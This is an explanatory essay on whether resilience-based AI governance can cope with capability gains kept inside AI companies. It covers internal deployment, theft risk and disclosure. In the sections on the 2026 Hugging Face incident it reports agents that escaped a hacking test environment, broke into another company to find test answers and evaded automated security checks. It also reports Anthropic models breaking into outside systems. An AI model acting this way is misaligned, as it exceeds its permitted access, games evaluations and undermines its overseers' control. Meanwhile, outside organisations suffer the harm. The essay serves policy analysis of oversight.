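# Whether resilience-based AI governance can respond to capability gains that never reach the market

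## What is resilience-based governance, and what does it need to see?

Resilience-based governance is an approach to the risks of a new technology in which governments let the technology spread, watch for harm, and focus on limiting the damage and recovering from it. They do not try to stop a dangerous capability from existing or from reaching many people. The approach's best-known advocates in artificial intelligence are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They belong to the gradualists, who expect AI to change society over decades because adoption is slow even when the models are good.

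Resilience-based governance works only if people outside the AI companies know what AI can do, and they mostly find out when a company releases a product. But a company can train a powerful model, use it on its own projects and never sell it. Could a resilient society cope with capability gains that stay inside a company, and would a legal duty to disclose them help?

### Preventing harm or recovering from it

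In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means working out what could go wrong and preventing it. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* quotes his definition of resilience as coping with unexpected dangers "after they have become manifest" and learning to bounce back. Wildavsky thought the safety policy of his day relied far too much on anticipation, an approach he called "trial without error".

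Wildavsky's argument was mostly about knowledge. *Risk and Safety* argues that a government that wants to prevent a harm must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. Governments often cannot know all this. A government that relies on resilience needs much less foresight, provided that society has plenty of general resources (wealth, knowledge, organisation, communication) that people can use to solve problems nobody predicted. However, the learning in this approach starts from experience of harm.

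According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, Wildavsky still preferred anticipation to resilience when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he leaned towards resilience, since prevention may then do more harm than good. He wrote that society must "sample the unknown in small doses" to keep its coping mechanisms in tune. The public gets these doses of AI when companies release each new model as a product, but when a company keeps a model internal, only its staff get them.

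Short objected that many hazards that look new are old ones that scientists discovered through research and careful monitoring, and that public health improved partly because governments took the lead in looking for them. This is a fair criticism. If deliberate monitoring can find a danger, then trial and error in the marketplace is not the only source of the knowledge that resilience depends on.

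In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) apply the idea to emerging technologies, including AI. They describe four tools. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance and reduces them to an acceptable level, while precaution holds a technology back until someone shows it is safe. Liability makes those at fault pay afterwards, and resilience limits harm and speeds recovery. Some of their resilience measures are procedures for detecting problems early, such as periodic review of rules, laws with an expiry date, and monitoring of products after sale. Others are prepared in advance, such as stockpiles, backup regulatory programmes, recalls and kill switches. Monitoring after sale and recalls require a product to have been sold, but stockpiles and expiry dates do not. Marchant and Stevens also concede that the case for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible.

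### The resilience programme for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) adopt Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience and build an AI policy around it. They see benefits and risks as arising "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", so they want governments to focus on how people use AI.

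"AI as Normal Technology" recommends protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, including the free press and fair labour markets. It also recommends building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Other proposals include early warning systems, duties to report adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software makers, in adopting AI. The paper considers all of these worth doing however AI develops. It is more careful about measures such as promoting competition, encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download, and spreading authority over several regulators. These would help if AI stays a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so the paper advises going ahead cautiously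 and being ready to change course.

Most of the defences operate downstream of the model, where an attack would occur. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they point to screening when an attacker tries to obtain materials.

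This is also why they oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain a powerful capability, such as licences to build models, bans on downloadable models and export controls on chips. They argue that it would not work, because the technical knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals ignore licences, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also argue that it would do damage even if it worked. When many applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms to spread in the 2000s. If only a few companies hold the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. And a society that has relied on restricting a capability is poorly prepared when it leaks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government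 Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) repeats the argument and estimates that publicly available AI trails the frontier by a few months at most, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only about that long.

This is awkward for their position, because a company that keeps its best model to itself brings about much of what they object to, with no government involved. One organisation holds the capability, only its staff can study it, and outside defenders cannot use it. If someone then stole the model, the theft would be one of the kinds of shock that, according to the essay, a resilient society must absorb, and few people would have prepared for it.

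### The feedback loop

Put in order, the recommendations amount to a loop with six steps, each of which depends on particular people noticing particular things.

1. Release. A company sells or publishes a model. Customers, rivals and journalists learn that it exists, and form a first idea of its abilities from the company's documents and their own trials.
2. Use. People put the model to work in settings its developer never tried. They and their employers see where it succeeds and where it fails.
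3. Visible harm or capability. Victims, security teams and independent researchers notice something specific, such as a fraud, a break-in, or a test in which the model does what no earlier model could.
4. Evidence. Researchers and regulators gather the cases and judge whether they form a pattern. The sources can be poor. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, draws on news reports and so inherits the biases of the press.
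5. Response. Software makers patch, hospitals tighten their procedures, suppliers of biological materials screen orders. They watch whether the attacks or accidents become rarer.
6. Revised rule. Legislators and agencies look at whether the existing rules coped, and change them. Some laws make this routine: IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) describes legal tools that give an agency authority to review its own programme periodically.

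The step from evidence to response can be automatic. An evidence-triggered rule imposes a burden only once a stated kind of evidence of risk or harm has appeared. AI developers have adopted a voluntary version called if-then commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains that under these commitments, certain safety or security measures follow if a model reaches a dangerous capability that the developer defined beforehand. This doesn't require predicting when the model will reach that capability, but someone has to establish that it has, and the same paper warns that disagreement on this point can block action.

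How well the loop protects people depends on two delays. The visibility lag is the time from when a capability first exists inside a laboratory to when outsiders who could respond learn of it. The response lag is the time from then until a protective measure takes effect. Resilience policy is largely an effort to shorten the response lag. The visibility lag gets less attention, presumably because a release normally ends it.

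### Models that work inside the company

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and does real work inside the company. It may have fewer safeguards than a public product and far more access, for example to the company's code and computing clusters. Some of these models later go on sale. An internal-only model is one that its developer uses or tests but does not plan to release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect that a growing number of the most capable systems will be used only inside their companies, possibly for as long as they are in service.

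Among internal uses, automated AI research stands out. It is the use of AI for the scientific and engineering work that makes AI more capable, including designing experiments, writing the code for them and analysing the results. Outsiders know little about how far it has gone. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks, standardised tests of ability that may not reflect what happens in practice. They propose that companies track things like how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. Customers would not come across this information because it concerns work inside the company.

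On these definitions, internal use is a form of deployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI lie in deployment does not by itself exclude models that have no customers. But outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them about such models because, as Kwon and Casper observe, internal deployment produces none of the user reports, independent research, media coverage or competitor scrutiny that make a public release visible.

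How much of the loop can run depends on what the developer does with a finished model. If the developer releases it immediately, every step can run and the visibility lag is short. If the release is late, every step can still run, but later, which may be good or bad. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society can strengthen its defences. This depends on people knowing what is coming. If the developer describes the capability and then waits to release it, hospitals and software makers have time to prepare. Waiting without telling anyone only lengthens the visibility lag. Toner limits her argument to misuse by bad actors, and is much less hopeful that adaptation can address the loss of control of AI systems themselves.

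When a developer shares a model only with selected partners, the loop continues on a smaller scale. The partners can see the capability and repair their own systems, but everyone else relies on what they pass on. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme for cyberdefence, important but insufficient, and they worry about the schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that lack the means to defend themselves. When a model is kept internal, there is no release, and only the developer's staff can observe its continued use. There is then no information for the later steps of the loop unless the company discloses something, an employee speaks out, or a harm spreads outside the company.

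| Step | Immediate release | Late release | Selected partners | Internal-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Public | Public, after a delay | Partners only | None |
| Use | Anyone | Anyone, after a delay | Partners and developer | Developer's staff |
| Visible harm or capability | Open to all | Open to all, after a delay | Partners, plus any victims | Developer, plus any victims |
| Evidence | Many independent sources | Developer's warnings at first, then many sources | Whatever partners share | Disclosure, leaks or spillover |
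| Response | All defenders | All defenders, early only with a warning | Partners first | Developer alone |
| Revised rule | Possible | Possible, perhaps late | Depends on partners' reports | Little to base it on |

### A market, or only information?

Resilience can work even where there is no product. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers. Trading firms generally guard their algorithms rather than sell them, but the harm could still prompt a response because the algorithms acted on public exchanges, where everyone could watch the prices. That information was enough in this case, though it came from the harm itself, which markets could survive.

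Another of their examples, by contrast, involves a mistake that was found only through outside use. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis. If a law had required Epic to publish its internal results before anyone bought the tool, the public would have received an honestly reported but misleading figure.

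The gradualists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The article says that fast capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and that information about them needs to reach the public quickly. A company could disclose this information without selling anything, so the gradualists' request does not depend on a market.

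A release informs outsiders that a capability exists, but it also gives them experience of the model under conditions its developer did not choose and lets people use it for defence. A good disclosure rule could substitute for a market release if hospitals, software makers and regulators only need to know that a capability exists in order to prepare. If they also need to experience the model or use it, somebody would also have to arrange access to a model that its owner does not want to release.

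## Why do gradualists expect unreleased gains to matter less?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a hidden model to have much less effect than people fear. They think a model that nobody outside the company uses will remain unfinished, because it needs real work to learn from, and that even a very capable model changes little until people use it. If so, outsiders who learn late about an internal-only model have missed a promising prototype, and they will still have years to adapt once the company tries to use it.

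### Practice, bottlenecks and power

The part about learning rests on a comparison between AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and self-driving cars in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and data from those drives improved the software. Engineers could not expand each round of testing nearly as fast because mistakes on the road, unlike mistakes in chess, can kill people.

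Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lot of valuable work to resemble driving. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI system must learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. New drugs and economic policies need trials on people, and societies probably won't let AI developers run such trials at the speed of a computer. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) discusses whether companies might use AI mainly to speed up AI research and delay useful products. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, fears this because the effects would reach the public more suddenly. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

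In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, better successors. He doesn't think that superintelligence or a transformed economy would follow automatically, because the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Developing a medical treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing replaces them. Factories took 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and change how they hired and trained workers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar case and expresses doubt that companies can get around such bottlenecks by deploying models internally.

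Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, making a fraction *p* of a job *s* times faster makes the whole job 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding and debugging became 100 times faster, the engineer would therefore work only about 1.5 times faster overall.

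But the result depends heavily on *p*. If AI sped up 90 per cent of the job a hundredfold, the whole job would go about 9 times faster, and at 99 per cent it would go about 50 times faster. The law therefore supports the gradualists only as long as a fair share of AI research stays slow.

The essay also separates capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable model has little power if people give it no access to money, machines or networks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore focus on what AI systems are allowed to do, for instance by monitoring them and granting only the access a task needs. They think the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to the technology's effects. However, the essay leaves out military AI, which a government could use without it ever reaching a market. A company that lets a model run its research has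 also already given the model work and access.

### What the two camps agree on

In the joint article that Asterisk published in November 2025, the gradualists and the *AI 2027* team define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It could do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave more or less as a normal technology. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, because when it takes over one part of the work, another part will limit the overall pace. They expect industries to hand tasks to AI slowly, as they come to trust it.

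Both sides also accept that strong AGI would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their framework to have failed or to be no longer useful.

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether a laboratory could develop strong AGI on its own. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Its authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce it by, say, making language models bigger. They treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Much of the dispute is about whether a laboratory can supply enough of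 that feedback itself.

Both camps warn that rapid AI progress in secret is potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination that may be necessary however transformative AI turns out to be. They want governments to look out for it. This shared warning fits less easily with the gradualists' view, since someone who thought that unreleased gains hardly mattered would have little reason to sign it. Narayanan and Kapoor probably consider a secret leap unlikely but would take it very seriously if it happened.

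Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the autumn of 2026 it was already doing so, at least in mathematics.

### Where a laboratory can check its own results

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time in three dimensions when an outside force acts on the fluid. This means that some quantity grows without limit and the solution stops being smooth. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, reports that the result came from the company's internal model. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result, found with Levent Alpöge, on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. He also accused OpenAI of misconduct.

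Mathematicians or proof-checking software can check a proof step by step without any customers being involved, and a laboratory can use such checks as feedback again and again, much as AlphaZero used the outcome of each game. OpenAI's model may well owe something to what the company learned from earlier products, but for mathematics the claim that powerful AI cannot be completed inside a laboratory now looks wrong. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) describes hundreds of findings that OpenAI published within a few months, many of them on problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer.

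Software is similar up to a point, because developers can run a program and see whether it passes their tests. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise the announcement at length in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, partly because the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines and Google released neither the code nor the logs. They still accept the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But passing tests doesn't show that anyone wants the program, so Narayanan's point about the other two thirds of the work still applies.

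Hacking is the hardest case for the gradualists, because an attack on a practice network either succeeds or fails, and a company can build as many practice networks as it likes. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan praises the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest until 2016, and the competing systems had to attack and defend without human help. He wants such contests to run continuously, because they measure the balance between attackers and defenders much more realistically than ordinary tests. That realism would also make them good places for an AI system to practise.

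Slow adoption doesn't help against misuse either. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay on government intervention that an attacker can cause harm without the organisational changes that slow a business's adoption of AI. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do, but defenders can hardly gain from a model they cannot use.

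Forethought, a research organisation, argued in a 2026 essay that a shortage of data would slow an explosion of AI progress but would not stop it. Automated AI research takes place in the developer's own laboratory, so when a model does a research task badly, the developer can see exactly what went wrong, collect better examples and try again without releasing anything.

Forethought also claims that the results would carry over to other work. A neural network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed to process text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. So AI researchers working inside a data centre might discover a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, and the company could then apply it to ordinary jobs. Recording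 the work of 1,000 people in one occupation for four months would provide about 300 years of experience.

This is plausible but speculative. AlphaZero is weak evidence about nursing or law, because a computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly. The transformer is a better example, though each new use needed fresh data. Forethought concedes that poor data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, that a shortage of computing power might block the explosion, and that firms may refuse to share their records. Even in its scenario, a company would eventually have to collect data from thousands of workers, which people would notice, but by then most of the gain in capability would have happened.

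### Are checkable tasks a special class?

Gradualists reply that mathematics and coding are unusual. In his keynote, Narayanan says that AI remains much better at verifiable tasks, where it is easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. Self-improvement might therefore make models much faster and cheaper to run, since engineers can measure speed and cost. He doesn't expect it to produce creativity, because researchers have no clear way to test for it.

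The best evidence for this view comes from Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. They then gave AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to produce papers of their own. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers, and both clearly failed. The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When their own automated reviews found serious flaws, they mostly added caveats.

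Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two papers, and that the reviewers knew they were reading machine-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The study also came out in August 2026, just before the autumn's mathematical results. Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of scientific insight, though he allowed for "a few counterexamples" in narrow areas of mathematics. That phrase is too weak to describe what models had done by the end of the autumn.

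The distinction still holds, since a proof is about as easy to check as anything. But it supports the gradualist position less than it did. Hard proofs seem to require considerable creativity, and a laboratory that can check the results of creativity doesn't need a test for creativity itself. Checkable tasks may also make up a small share of the economy yet include much of what matters most here: breaking into computers, writing software and making AI systems more efficient. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid progress on such tasks to continue, but doubt that it will turn into an explosion. They say they plan to watch closely how far it goes.

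### What the gradualists concede

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they say so little about recursive self-improvement (RSI). They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved." The joint article quotes this footnote. Elsewhere in the post, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

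Narayanan repeats in his keynote that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he also accepts that a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement. The event that would most undermine the gradualist forecast could therefore happen inside a company without any product being released. Even people who think this unlikely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, need some way to notice if it is happening.

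Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of people who promise to reconsider when AI does something dramatic, then choose a new test once it has. Narayanan has said in advance what evidence would sway him. He told Cotra that he would find it most convincing if someone developed an AI's skill at a real-world task, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, purely or mostly in a laboratory. He said his views would also change substantially if AI systems inside the companies building them were rapidly gaining authority, to the point of leading teams and moving large sums of money.

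Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their public leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system that would report when agents cross important capability thresholds. Outsiders can test any model they can access. But they need a company's cooperation to test an internal-only model or to learn how much authority the company gives it, which is why Narayanan supports transparency about internal use.

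## How can a model that is never sold cause harm?

Strangers can't use a model without customers to write phishing emails or plan a biological attack, which is the kind of misuse that most resilience policy addresses. But someone could steal the model, or an insider could misuse it. Its developer could use it to build a stronger model, and it could cause an accident during testing or ordinary work inside the company. Outsiders would probably notice an accident sooner than the other problems, if its effects reached them.

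### Theft and insiders

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that it is "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model, because this kind of industrial espionage happens all the time. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post from the same team, the AI Futures Project, predicts that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project even if the American public didn't. It compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies. A hostile government could therefore know more about a hidden model than do the hospitals and power companies it might attack.

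The company might detect the theft and warn the authorities, but a thief has no reason to announce it. Most victims would learn of the stolen model only when someone used it against them, and even then they might not recognise it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described an attack on it by AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and still did not know which model the agents ran on.

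An insider could misuse an internal model without stealing it. Companies run some internal models with reduced safeguards, and if only a few employees have access, few people could notice the misuse. An employee could use the model for fraud or hacking, or executives could use it to gain an advantage over competitors and governments. This risk has the least evidence behind it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) warns more generally that a growing gap between internal and public models would give the leading AI companies more power relative to everyone else. It also mentions a more speculative danger, that malicious actors could deliberately train unwanted goals into a model.

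A company that used a better model to outmanoeuvre its regulators might look well run. Outsiders would probably learn what it had done only from a whistleblower, if at all, whereas a fraud has a victim who may eventually complain.

### Models that build stronger models

A company that uses a model to develop its successor harms nobody at first, so outsiders have nothing to notice. Toner and colleagues draw on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One participant from a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Participants identified two dangers in this automation. As AI does more of the research, people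 understand and control it less, and faster progress leaves everyone less time to react to new capabilities.

The CSET report warns of "major strategic surprise". In this scenario, AI research speeds up enormously in secret, and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company, when the impact is suddenly very large. The visibility lag would end only when the effects began, so society would go through the whole response lag with those effects already under way. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. The report adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

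The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects secrecy by default. In a post replying to readers, it predicted that "AI's scariest capabilities will stay secret". Partly for this reason, it expected only 4 per cent of people to name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even once AI systems had become advanced hackers. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps a model to itself, officially because it is dangerous but really because the company wants to concentrate on AI research.

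Max Harms, one of the critics the post answers, expected companies to release their advanced models. Anton Leicht, another critic, argued that companies would need fast, successful deployment to justify their enormous investment in computing power. The AI Futures Project replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. It cited Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion although it had never made a product.

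That example is weaker than it looks, since a small research company needs far less money than one building the largest data centres. But Leicht's objection also has a gap, because a company can pay for a secret model by selling a weaker one, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing in the summer of 2026. One of the worrying capabilities still became public that July because of an accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

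In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. One, a prototype used by only a few staff, was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies this prototype as the main driver of an intrusion into Hugging Face. Agents running on it, and some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, were taking a test of hacking skill with reduced safeguards. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

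Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected software, tells its maker about a flaw and restarts the tests | OpenAI and the software maker |
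| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but neither company yet knows that OpenAI's models were behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alarm on its own network, finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
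| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that it never intended to release the unnamed model | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the earlier warning signs | The public |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using AI to sort its security alerts. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When the staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and did in hours what would usually take days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had meanwhile run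 code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It made the connection three days later, after investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

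The public learned all this in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the unnamed model "pre-release", which suggested an upcoming product, and said that its own security team had discovered the activity. A week later it explained that the model was an internal-only prototype. By then, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Reuters had reported that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI made its first public statement about the intrusion eight weeks after the first sighting in late May, and the public did not hear about that sighting for three months. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded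 the earlier signs.

Some accidents affect only the company running the model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal-only model gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. No other company had any way to notice, and the public knows about it because OpenAI included it in the report.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three of the company's models, including an internal research model, had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

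### Did resilience work?

Resilience largely worked in this case, even though OpenAI had not sold the prototype to anyone. Outsiders saw the harm, and the victim contained it without knowing where it came from. A freely downloadable model helped, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders need wide access to AI. Others then adapted. Anthropic checked its records, and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Defenders also gained some time to prepare before many other models, including open ones, reach similar capabilities, which OpenAI expects to happen soon. July 2026 looked a good deal like the period of "safety chaos" that, in Thompson's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor, new technologies normally go through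 before regulation catches up.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, also sees an ordinary corporate failure. She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, contained its models badly and exposed another company to harm. She wants lawmakers to require incident reports, independent audits and better security, and to make companies liable for the damage. She considers these measures more useful than a kill switch. OpenAI's later account partly supports her argument. Staff had seen warning signs and let the tests go on, although the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about.

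Klonick points out, however, that most AI rules don't apply to internal use. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents, for example, covers only models placed on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Outsiders learned what the prototype could do only because it did harm. They were also lucky that the victim was Hugging Face, which works with AI every day and had people who could investigate an attack by AI agents. By contrast, the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing. A company can recover from a break-in by changing its passwords and rebuilding its servers, but there is no such remedy for a pathogen that has already spread.

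OpenAI might have found the agents without Hugging Face's help, because the alarm on 19 July concerned its own network. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have told the public about an intrusion that no victim had reported. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood found the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans. A model that hid from both would leave defenders much less evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

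## How far ahead of public knowledge are the laboratories?

The public learned of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion because of an accident. AI companies have revealed several other unreleased models by choice, sometimes with dates. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's staff used a model for six weeks before the company announced it, and a related product reached the public nine weeks after the announcement.

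### Claude Mythos Preview

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be very capable. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the review was meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

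In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public. On 7 April it announced the model, published the system card and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Outside testers, including government bodies, also examined the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, did not require it to hold the model back.

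Meanwhile, Anthropic was using the model heavily. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, describes staff using the model for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with frequent human involvement and sometimes without. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. It could not change who had access to what, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic, such as planting flaws in code or tampering with the training data of later models. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

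According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this kind of access turns capability into power, and Anthropic granted it before the public had been told that the model existed. The company also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they were dangerous in this case but conceded that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the assessment, either to avoid helping criminals or to protect commercial secrets. Its technical staff can read the full text, and it promised to show the missing parts to some outside reviewers.

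On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first model of the Mythos tier that anyone could use. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra restrictions, and that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Fable 5 either refuses questions about computer security, biology or chemistry or passes them to a weaker model. The public therefore got the general abilities of the Mythos tier, but not the hacking ability that had made Anthropic cautious.

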